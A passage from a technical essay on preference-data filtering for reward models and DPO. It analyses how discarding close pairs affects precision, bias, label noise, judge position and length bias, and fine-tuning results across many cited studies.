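The filter removes the pairs that isolate the fine trait. An analyst can still estimate the trait's weight as half the difference between the gaps of 5 and 3 logits, but this requires distinguishing a win rate of 99.3% from one of 95.3%. The unit variances of these pairs are 150.4 and 22.1, compared with 5.1 for a direct comparison at 1 logit. With an equal split between the two kinds of pair, the variance of the weight for a budget of one judgment is (2 × 150.4 + 2 × 22.1) ÷ 4, or 86.3. The filtered data therefore require about 17 times as many judgments as direct comparison for the same precision. The best split, with 72% of the judgments on the 5-logit pairs, only reduces this to 14 times.

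In this example, the fine trait adds a point to every answer, right or wrong. Other traits count only in good answers; for example, elegance is worth little in a proof that fails. If the trait adds its point only to correct answers, the analyst has to compare wrong answers with correct ones that have the trait, a gap of 5 logits, and with correct ones that lack it, a gap of 4. Estimating the trait's weight this way takes about 81 times as many comparisons as comparing the two kinds of correct answers directly.

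Some real traits seem to work this way. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes/no criteria for scoring a response. Two strong responses to one medical question tied until a language model compared them and added a criterion that only one met, calling for urgent imaging. But the paper also sorts such rubric changes into 21 types, and for 11 of these, pairs from a stronger model and pairs from a weaker one prompted the change about equally often (closer than 55 to 45), so many traits evidently distinguish weaker answers too.

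### How lost precision becomes bias

More comparisons would fix the problem if training simply maximized the likelihood. In practice, developers usually add a penalty on large weights or stop training early, which keeps poorly supported weights small. A penalty works like a prior belief that the weight is close to zero. If this belief is a normal curve with a variance of 1, the estimate keeps on average about

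share kept = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate without the penalty)

With 100 comparisons, that variance is 0.05 when every pair isolates the fine trait, so the estimate shrinks to 95% of its true size. When the analyst has to use the pairs at 3 and 5 logits, the variance is 0.86 and the estimate shrinks to 54% of its true size.

| Comparisons | Trait isolated | After the filter | After the filter, if the trait counts only in correct answers |
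|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 54% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 92% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 96% |

These figures are approximations that work best when both answers win fairly often. At 5 logits, the worse answer has a 71% chance of never winning in 50 comparisons. Averaging over all possible outcomes of the 100 comparisons gives 58% instead of 54%, so the approximation is reasonable here.

In practice, the penalty usually applies to all the weights. If it covers correctness as well as the fine trait, and the win rates come out exactly as expected, 100 filtered comparisons leave the fine trait with 33% of its weight and correctness with 72%. If 50 comparisons isolated each trait instead, the fine trait would keep 91% and correctness 65%, so correctness would lose more.

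Early stopping has a similar effect. A model whose weights start at zero predicts 50% for every pair, and the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the error in that prediction. For pairs that isolate the fine trait, the error is 23 percentage points. In the filtered data, the 5-logit pairs push the trait's weight up by 49 points and the 3-logit pairs push it down by 45. The average push is 2 points, about 11 times weaker than the push from pairs that isolate the trait.

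The table also shows that the bias shrinks as the amount of data grows. Preference data sets often have more than 100,000 pairs, but these pairs are used to estimate many weights. For a model with 4,096 features, 150,000 pairs amount to only about 37 per feature.

### Which pairs isolate a trait

A pair can isolate a trait even when its two responses differ widely in value. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model repair rejected responses with as few changes as possible. In one example, the question is how to get the last element of a Python list, and the repair changes L[0] to L[-1]. The two responses are almost identical, but one is right and the other wrong, so the pair would pass a margin filter. Adding such pairs raised a small reward model's accuracy on the hard subset of the benchmark RewardBench from 45.0% to 54.8% with one judge model, and from 41.2%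 to 43.6% with another. A filter on the true gap in value therefore removes isolating pairs only when the isolated trait is worth little by itself.

A filter on the rated gap can remove more fine distinctions. When the judge scored a response and its repaired version without knowing that one was a repair of the other, it often gave them nearly equal scores. When it saw the original score and the repair history, its scores differed more clearly, and the reward model trained on them did better.

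A filter can also keep pairs that differ in several fine traits at once. Suppose there are three such traits, each worth 1 logit, and one answer in each pair is better on two of them and equal on the third. The gap is 2 logits, so the filter keeps the pair. An analyst can estimate each weight by combining the three possible kinds of pair, and needs only 1.4 times as many comparisons as with pairs that isolate each trait. The loss is severe mainly for traits that vary only alongside something much more important.

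Some filters are more likely to lose fine distinctions because they do more than apply a threshold. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, sets a minimum gap and then keeps only the four pairs with the widest gaps for each instruction.

### Evidence from reward models

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's reward models were most accurate on pairs where annotators graded one response "significantly better", and less accurate on pairs whose responses were more similar. Even a perfect model would mispredict many judgments on close pairs, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the models were too coarse.

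Models can learn small differences when the labels are exact. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that scores a robot's progress from camera images. When checked against rewards calculated by the task environments, the model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly across reward differences from 0.06 to 0.7.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Zhou and colleagues, who varied the smallest rated gap they allowed among the repaired pairs:

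| Minimum rated gap | Accuracy on the hard subset | Average of four subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 79.9% |

(The paper gives the first average as 79.2%, but its subset scores average 76.9%.) The researchers suggest that the highest threshold may have removed subtle pairs the model needed. But the drop is small, and accuracy on the safety subset rose at the same step. The threshold also left the original, unrepaired pairs in the training data. The reward model learned to match differences in score, not choices, so wide pairs didn't become uninformative as they do under Bradley-Terry. The result is at most weak evidence of a loss of fine distinctions, and it also shows that a moderate filter can help.

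*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested a more drastic filter, which discarded the 90% of pairs with the smallest differences. The trained model's performance fell sharply on two benchmarks. The researchers concluded that some harder pairs are worth keeping, but the drop may also be due to training on only a tenth of the data.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested models only on pairs in which a participant had called one response "much better", because participants who repeated the task three days later were less consistent on "slightly better" pairs. A model could do well on such a test and still be poor at fine distinctions.

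Zhang and colleagues' work on rubrics offers indirect evidence about strong answers. Rubrics written from the prompt alone agreed with a judge model's preferences on 66% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Refining the rubrics with four comparisons between great responses raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49%.

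They then trained a language model with each set of rubrics. On health questions, its win rate against a fixed opponent was 21.7% with the original rubrics, 22.4% with rubrics revised after comparing two good responses, and 26.5% with rubrics revised after comparing two great ones. Four comparisons between great responses raised it to 31.4%. Part of the gain may come from facts in the better responses. Still, methods that pair the best response with the worst never compare two excellent responses to the same prompt, so they miss whatever could be learned from such comparisons.

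### Pairs that are close only on average

A pair can also look close because strong preferences cancel out. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one by 2 logits, and the other 40% prefer the long one by just as much. The short answer wins 58% of the time, as it would if everyone preferred it by 0.3 logits. A filter that removes pairs with a small average gap would discard this one, even though nobody finds the two answers equally good.

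*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two data sets with several human judgments per pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In samples of these pairs, the most common source of disagreement was length, which played a part in 38% of cases from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%.

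*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. A tie-breaking rule would therefore decide the expert "majority" on about half the pairs, and the recorded winner of those pairs can be arbitrary.

If tastes on length are evenly split, a single reward model for everyone may lose little when a filter removes these pairs, because the right average weight on length is about zero and regularization pulls it there anyway. With a 60-40 split, the model would miss a real majority preference. A system that adapts to individual users would lose much more, because it needs to learn who likes short answers.

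Filtering by a reward model's predicted gap may miss pairs on which annotators diverge. On HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on average ratings. The mean difference between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when most called a tie. On MultiPref, using small score differences to find divergent pairs worked slightly worse than chance. Models that predicted both a mean and a variance for each response were better at finding these pairs, and just as good at predicting which response people preferred.

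Even a perfectly measured 50-50 split doesn't show what caused it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when each anonymous judge answers once and must pick a winner, the same split can come from random answers, lasting differences between people, or indifference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also warns that some annotators answer without having an underlying preference.

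Asking the same person twice helps distinguish indifference from disagreement between people. If everyone answers at random, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. But if half the population prefers one answer by 2 logits and the other half prefers the other by the same amount, two people disagree 50% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers only 21% of the time. Letting judges abstain also reveals indifference. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on simulated data, but a developer could try them on a sample of close pairs before deciding whether to discard the rest.

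### Whether the final model needs fine distinctions

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that a reward model should do more than pick a winner. A model that always finds the best of three responses may still be unable to tell the second from the third. Whether losing such fine distinctions matters depends on how training uses the scores. It may not matter much if the reward model can still steer training away from bad answers.

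Zhang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* that distinctions among the best responses matter most. With the usual penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β), up to a constant, so high-scoring responses come to dominate. In their calculations, a reward that reverses the order of the best responses makes the win rate collapse under strong training, while one that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly comes close to the optimum.

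Their formula also gives how much performance is lost when a reward is coarse but otherwise accurate. Here, each score is the response's percentile among the starting model's responses, from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the trained model's response beats one from the starting model. A smaller β means stronger training.

| Order of the top tenth | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.0% | 98.0% |
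| Random | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| Reversed | 89.0% | 91.9% |

If a reward model can't distinguish among the best tenth of responses, the win rate is half a percentage point lower under mild training and three points lower under strong training. Even a difference of a few points could matter a great deal, because a win rate measures only how often a response is better, not by how much. For example, responses in the top tenth might differ in whether they send a patient for urgent imaging.

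Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Discretizing Reward Models* and argue that coarse rewards can train better models. In one example, the prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers, but one reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, slightly below a player who hadn't won. To remove such differences between correct answers, they estimated how uncertain each score was, grouped responses whose scores were probably equivalent, and gave each group a whole-number reward.

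In a comparison of grouped and raw scores across 24 training set-ups, grouping improved the results by more than one standard deviation in 10 set-ups and never worsened them by that much. In one set-up, however, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs broke down. This fall was within one standard deviation only because the results varied so widely between runs.

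Another of their experiments is much like the example of correctness and a fine trait. In 80% or 90% of the pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the two responses were equally correct and differed only in whether they used hedging words such as "possibly", and the hedged response was preferred. Language models trained on the raw scores followed instructions less well as training went on, and with the 80-20 mixture they also hedged far too much. Grouping the scores limited these problems.

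Filtering out pairs with a small gap in correctness would have removed all the hedging pairs, so the experiment supports the premise that reward models learn fine traits from close pairs. It also shows that learning such traits can be harmful, because nobody wanted this one. But filtering pairs before training differs from grouping scores afterward, because a filtered reward model still gives finely graded scores. Where the model lacks evidence, those scores may reflect chance patterns in the data.

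How much harm it does to lose a distinction also depends on what the model already tends to write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for simplified language models. Errors in the scores of poor responses are mostly harmless as long as those scores stay below the current average, because training still makes such responses rarer. But training can stall on mediocre responses that the model already produces often, and scoring these too low can speed up progress. By the same reasoning, a filter does the most harm when it hides the difference between a common, decent answer and a rare, excellent one.

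## Are judgments on close pairs too noisy to keep?

The strongest case for a margin filter is that judges can be unreliable on close pairs. They may misread a response, answer carelessly or pick the longer text, and a model trained on the resulting labels learns those mistakes.

Some experiments seem to support dropping close pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF comparisons, using either all the pairs or only those with the widest predicted gaps in preference. They used each reward model to train a language model, then had GPT-4 compare its answers with the ones annotators had preferred. For Llama 2 7B, the win rate rose from 80% with all the pairs to 90% with the 60% of pairs that had the widest gaps. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 64% with all the pairs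 to 75% with the half that had the widest gaps.

"Noise" can mean several things, however, and discarding close pairs is a good remedy for only some of them.

### Randomness that the model already expects

Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges choose the worse item 45% of the time when the gap is 0.2 logits. The fit uses these choices to estimate the gap, so they are no reason to discard the pair.

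Lin and colleagues argue that even this randomness does harm. They compare the training loss computed from a single label with the loss expected over many labels, and conclude that the two are closer when gaps are wide. But their formula multiplies two averages as if a pair's win probability and its score gap were unrelated. For one pair with a correctly estimated gap d, the two possible losses are −log p and −log(1 − p), which differ by d. The average squared error is therefore

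d² × p(1 − p)

This error is zero at a tie, because the loss is log 2 whichever response wins. It is largest when the two responses are 2.4 logits apart, and its formula is the same as the one for the information a pair provides about the scale. A developer who tried to minimize this error would keep the ties and discard the pairs that are most informative about the scale.

So the theory doesn't explain the gains. Reward models trained on filtered data picked the right response about as often as those trained on everything, but their "calibrated accuracy" was higher. This is the average of σ(score gap), which measures a model's confidence. Filtering had apparently made the score differences larger. In reinforcement learning, larger differences give the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting, and this may account for part of the higher win rates.

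### Labels flipped at a constant rate

Now suppose that judges press the wrong button on a fraction ε of all judgments, whatever the pair. The recorded win rate is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

It changes only 1 − 2ε times as fast as p, so the information about the gap becomes

(1 − 2ε)² × [p(1 − p)]² ÷ [q(1 − q)]

With a flip rate of 20%, this gives:

| Gap (logits) | Recorded win rate | Information without flips | Information with flips | Share kept | Fitted gap if the analyst ignores flips |
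|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.090 | 36% | 0 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.197 | 0.060 | 31% | 0.57 |
| 2.4 | 75% | 0.076 | 0.011 | 15% | 1.10 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.045 | 0.004 | 9% | 1.22 |

This kind of noise hurts clear pairs more than close ones. At a gap of 2.4 logits, genuine upsets happen only 8% of the time, so the flips outnumber them. The flips lower the best gap for estimating a single weight from 2.4 to about 1.7 logits. An analyst who ignores them also underestimates wide gaps proportionally more than narrow ones, and no gap can appear wider than log 4, or 1.4 logits. Discarding the close pairs would therefore leave the labels that flips distort most.

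A few very clear pairs are still worth including to estimate the flip rate. If judges pick an obviously worse answer 20% of the time, the flip rate is about 20%, and the analyst can build it into the fit. Close pairs are no use for this. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that careful and careless annotators produce statistically similar labels on close calls, so telling them apart takes many audited judgments.

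### Noise that shrinks and filters that inflate

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) consider a different kind of error, which changes the gap before the judge chooses. They show that such errors shrink the fitted weights towards zero and that keeping only pairs with large margins inflates them, so they recommend this filter to offset the shrinkage.

The two distortions needn't cancel. Suppose an error raises or lowers each gap by 2 logits with equal probability. A fit to all the pairs then estimates true gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3 logits as 0.08, 0.45 and 1.83. If a developer keeps only pairs whose gap, including the error, exceeds 2 logits in either direction, only the raised gaps remain, and the fit gives 2.2, 3 and 5. The smallest gap then appears to be almost half the largest, when it is actually a fifteenth. Deng and colleagues themselves warn that the weights can grow without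 limit if the remaining labels contain no upsets.

Their selection method uses two predicted gaps, one from an existing reward model and one from a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. It converts each gap into a probability that the label is right, then combines the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Two probabilities of 0.8 give 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.5. The two gaps were weakly correlated, so a pair with a small gap under one model often had a large gap under the other.

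They tested several selections of 2,000 pairs by training Llama 3.2 3B with DPO and having GPT-4 judge the results. The table shows win rates in percent:

| Training pairs | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Widest reward-model margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Margin near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative margin | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
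| Combined method | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

A negative margin means that the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Models trained on these pairs scored 15 to 57 points lower than models trained on a random selection, while those trained on pairs with margins near zero scored 5 to 10 points lower. Close pairs were therefore less useful for training, but much of the filter's benefit probably came from removing pairs whose labels the reward model contradicted. On larger models, the combined method also did better with a tenth of UltraFeedback than DPO did with all of it. For Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 was 19.5% with the combined method and 17.3% with DPO.

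### Extra noise on close pairs alone

The case for discarding close pairs is much stronger if judges make extra errors only on those pairs. At a flip rate of 40%, a judgment on an evenly matched pair keeps (1 − 2 × 0.4)², or 4%, of its information.

In the sky example, measuring the gap between A and its padded copy B to within 0.1 logits took about 400 direct judgments, or 8,100 if judges compared each answer with D. If judges flip 40% of their labels on A and B and none on the wide pairs, direct comparison takes about 10,200 judgments, so comparing each answer with D takes fewer. The two methods take the same number of judgments at a flip rate of about 39%. At 30%, direct comparison still needs only about 2,500.

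Developers often cite agreement rates as evidence that judgments on close pairs are noisy. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs they graded "significantly better", and on 68%, 61% and 55% of the pairs in the three progressively weaker grades. If the model always identified the better response, these rates would correspond to average gaps of about 1.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 logits, with no extra noise. A falling agreement rate can't show whether close pairs have extra noise, because judges who flip 40% of labels at a gap of 1 logit produce the same 55% as judges who flip none at a gap of 0.2.

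Newer data suggest fewer errors, but they were selected for agreement. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) held back one annotator's vote at a time in HelpSteer3 and checked it against the others. The held-back vote matched the others 96% of the time when they expressed only a slight preference, and always when they expressed a stronger one. But the audit covered only cases in which the other annotators agreed, and the dataset had already kept only the three most similar judgments per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.89. Zhang and colleagues, who kept every annotator's vote in their study of disagreement, report 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. The annotators and instructions also differed, but keeping only the most similar judgments must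 explain some of the gap.

When Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. Random labels would have left it near 50%, so the result suggests more than ordinary randomness. The reason may be that the model that predicted the gaps had trained on the same labels. A wrong label would have pulled its pair's predicted gap towards zero, so wrong labels would have collected among the pairs that appeared close.

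Because gaps add up, a developer can test directly for extra noise. If comparisons with other items place two answers 1 logit apart, judges who see the two together should prefer the better one 73% of the time. If they do so only 55% of the time, the flip rate on that pair is about 40%.

### Length, order and other surface cues

Judges may also respond to something irrelevant, such as length. Suppose a judge adds half a logit to the longer response in every pair. If two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 62% of the time. If one response is better by 3 logits, it wins 97% of the time when it is longer and 92% when it is shorter. Length changes the win rate less in the wide pair, but the shift is still half a logit, so a model trained only on wide pairs learns the same preference for length. Dropping close pairs removes this preference only if judges fall back on length when they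 can't see a difference in quality.

Order effects offer a way to tell these two habits apart, because a researcher can show the same pair twice with the positions swapped. Let b be the bonus, in logits, for the first position. Then

P(first position wins twice) ÷ P(second position wins twice) = e^(2b)

whatever the gap. Half the logarithm of this ratio estimates b, separately for close and wide pairs. If b stays the same as the gap widens, judges add the bonus everywhere. If it falls to zero, they use position only as a fallback.

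Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four model judges compare summaries of 200 news articles in both orders. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary shown both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%, so b was about 2 logits. When the article came last, the same judge favoured the second position by about 0.6 logits. In seven of eight settings, judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

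Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges fall back on order when they can't tell two texts apart, but their data can't confirm it. Nearly all their pairs were close paraphrases, and the pairs whose winner changed with the order were hardly more alike than the rest. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges and found that order mattered much more when the quality gap was small. However, they counted each order-dependent verdict as a tie when calculating the gap, so the result partly follows from their method. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) measured the gap with reviewers' scores of scientific papers instead, and found a significant but weak relationship. A constant bonus for one position would also produce this pattern, since it changes the winner more often when the gap is small.

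Position bias varies greatly between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, choosing the second in both orders on 68 pairs and the first on 38. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no preference for either position among human annotators. An analyst who records the order can include it as a feature in the model. A pair of equally good items then keeps 79% of the information it would give without the bias if the favored position gets a 1 logit advantage, and 42% if it gets 2 logits.

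Some cues also affect judgments on wide pairs. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined mathematics problems where one answer was right and the other wrong. When the weaker model had the right answer, judges often picked it less than 20% of the time, perhaps because the stronger model wrote more convincingly. A filter that removes pairs with a small true gap would keep all these pairs, including the mislabeled ones.

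Removing the cue from the responses is often better. In Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. After they kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

### Relevant and irrelevant differences

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, extend this idea to every difference between two responses. They score a pair by

[σ(reward gap) − 0.5] ÷ (edit distance + difference in log-probability + 1)

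The reward gap represents the differences a developer wants the model to learn. The edit distance counts the tokens that differ between the two texts, and the last difference compares how likely the starting model was to write each one. A pair scores well if one text is much better than the other but the two are otherwise similar, like the Python answers that differed only in whether they used L[0] or L[-1].

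They trained small models with DPO on preference sets built from the same 60,000 prompts. A set's average score correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Sets of responses from a single model scored highest, and models often learn well from their own responses anyway, which may explain part of the correlation.

The worst sets paired a response from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and always labelled the stronger model's response as better. Training on them lowered Llama 3.2 1B's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%, and the model picked up stylistic habits such as using emojis. When a reward model chose the winner of the same pairs instead, the win rate rose to 20.0%.

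Huang and Goyal then used the score to choose pairs from existing responses. For Llama 2 7B's own responses, this reduced the average edit distance from 427 to 370 tokens and the reward gap by only 11%. Performance improved in all their settings.

But the score gives a balanced pair zero, even if the pair would reveal a lot about trade-offs. The method suits a developer who already trusts the reward model's weights and wants to pass them on cleanly.

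### Judging again instead of discarding

A developer can also collect repeated judgments on a close pair, but Lin and colleagues reject this as too expensive. They calculate that estimating one pair's win rate to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 judgments when the rate is between 30% and 70%, depending on the confidence required. But a reward model estimates weights that all the pairs share, so training it doesn't require knowing each pair's win rate. Collecting 97 judgments on different pairs usually provides more information about those weights than collecting 97 on the same pair.

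Collecting several votes on the same pair makes more sense when good pairs are scarce. The developer should then keep the votes separate, because near a tie, a majority label from three judges contains only three quarters of the information in their votes and makes small gaps look 50% larger. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, one with majority labels and one with every vote. On pairs that most annotators called ties, the majority-label model gave its preferred response an average win probability of 66%, compared with 58% for the model trained on every vote.

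Collecting more votes doesn't correct a bias that all the votes share, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave the majority of its votes to the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order would only make that majority look more certain, so the second judgment should swap the order.

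If the developer keeps only pairs with the same winner in both orders, the position bonus b cancels exactly, but every gap d doubles, because the odds on the better response become e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d). Keeping both votes and recording the order avoids this doubling.

Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and had them write an analysis of each summary first. When judges rated one criterion at a time, the two changes together cut disagreement between the two orders in which the summaries were shown by 44 to 65%. The judges then called 51 to 67% of comparisons equal in both orders and named a consistent winner in only 9 to 29%. A model that allows for ties can still use these answers. Offering "equal" without the analysis sometimes made the judges less consistent.

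Repeat judgments from the same person, which help to separate differences in taste from indifference, also measure how large those differences are. Saravanan and colleagues code each answer as +1 or −1 and prove that

disagreement between people − disagreement of a person with themselves = ½ × variance of people's average answers

In the earlier example of an evenly split population, the difference is 29 percentage points.

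## What fine-tuning experiments found about large and small gaps

The most direct test of a margin filter is to fine-tune the same language model on different selections of pairs and compare the results. Most of these experiments train with DPO and evaluate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a judge model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its "length-controlled" win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to pick longer answers. At this sample size, a win rate of 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence on its own.

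### Experiments that favour wide gaps

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked pairs by how badly a model predicted their labels. They split the data in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and used each model to score the other half. After three such splits, they averaged each pair's loss, −log σ(predicted gap). They then trained a new model only on the pairs with the lowest loss.

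The hardest pairs are those where the model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one, so their predicted gaps are wide. Their loss is higher than that of pairs with close scores because the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and rises as the rejected response scores further above the chosen one.

Training on the easiest half of the UltraFeedback pairs instead of all of them raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them from easy to hard, so the gain came mainly from leaving the hard pairs out.

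Gao and colleagues think that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. When they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. If that trend continues, much larger models may need little filtering. They doubt that the hard pairs are mostly mislabelled, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller data set didn't help. But this only rules out most of those labels being wrong, because if 40% of them were wrong, reversing them all would leave 60% wrong.

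In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) controlled the gap more precisely. For each prompt, they drew 200 responses from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. They then selected seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven positions make 21 kinds of pair, and they trained four different models on each kind.

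For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean score gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. If scores follow a normal curve, the best and worst of 200 responses are about 5.5 standard deviations apart on average, so this wider gap did worse than a gap of four. The win rate was only 34.6% when the same chosen response was paired with one a single standard deviation below it. None of the 84 trained models performed worse than before training.

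Training on best-against-worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Their final recipe uses the best of all the responses as the chosen response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. They treat the worst of five as roughly two standard deviations below the mean, but under a normal curve it averages only about 1.2 below. The exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding extreme outliers. With 400 responses per prompt, the recipe reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best against worst, but other researchers had already reached 48.2% by pairing the best and worst of only five responses.

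### How DPO can make both answers less likely

One proposed reason close pairs train badly is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose training divides the chosen response's probability by e⁵ (about 150) and the rejected one's by e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million). With β at 0.1, the score gap grows by 0.1 × (15 − 5) = 1 logit, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 even though the model is now less likely to write the response people preferred. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse.

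The gradients show when this is likely. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, and g_r that of the rejected one. A DPO step moves the model's parameters in the direction g_c − g_r, so for a small step

change in log p(chosen) ∝ |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

change in log p(rejected) ∝ g_c · g_r − |g_r|²

Suppose the two gradients have lengths 10 and 12. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the changes are proportional to +40 and −84, as the developer wants. If the cosine is 0.95, they are proportional to −14 and −30. Both are negative because the two responses now depend on the parameters in almost the same way, so pushing one down also pulls the other down.

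The risk depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses, not on how close they are in value. A pair close in value may not be at risk, but a near-duplicate pair is, even when the gap in value is wide, as with the two Python answers that differed only in an index.

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between the two responses' ratings, then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance on AlpacaEval fell steadily as the gaps narrowed, which they suggest is due to displacement.

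Some of their other results count against this explanation. They measured how far apart the two responses in each pair were in an embedding model, which represents texts as points in space. Pairs with small rated gaps tended to be further apart than pairs with large gaps. They suspect the embedding model is at fault, but if the measurement is right, UltraFeedback's close pairs are not mostly near-duplicates. Three methods designed to prevent displacement also scored only 4.3 to 4.6%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. The score was 6.2% when they discarded the half of the pairs that another method, CHES, flagged as most likely to cause displacement. Displacement can occur in DPO, but these experiments don't show that it caused the poor results on close pairs.

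### Using the text of close pairs

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, keeps the close pairs but trains on them differently. It sorts the pairs from the widest rated gap to the narrowest and applies DPO to all but the last 7,387, about 12% of UltraFeedback. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on those last pairs, which raises the average log-probability per token of the chosen response. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

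| Training | Length-controlled | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 8.9 | 30.4 |
| Supervised training on all chosen responses | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, closest tenth swapped with the next closest | 8.7 | 30.3 |

Mistral 7B also scored higher on AlpacaEval after MixDPO (7.7%) than after DPO (5.1%). But on Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses a model as judge, the Llama model scored lower after MixDPO (16.6%) than after DPO (20.4%).

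In the run shown in the last row of the table, DPO trained on the closest tenth of the pairs, and the supervised stage used the next closest. The whole gain over Gao and colleagues' method disappeared, which suggests that applying DPO to the very closest pairs does harm.

The supervised stage trains only on the preferred response in each close pair, so its result doesn't show that the comparisons are useful. If the judge had picked the other response, the model would have trained on that one instead, and the judge rated it almost as highly. The result therefore supports keeping the texts of close pairs as examples of good writing. According to Pang and colleagues, the supervised stage also counteracts DPO's tendency towards long answers. That would raise the length-controlled score without teaching the model any fine distinctions.

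The amount of supervised training matters too. Moving 18,653 pairs to the supervised stage lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, and moving 30,653 lowered it to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

### Experiments that favour small or middling gaps

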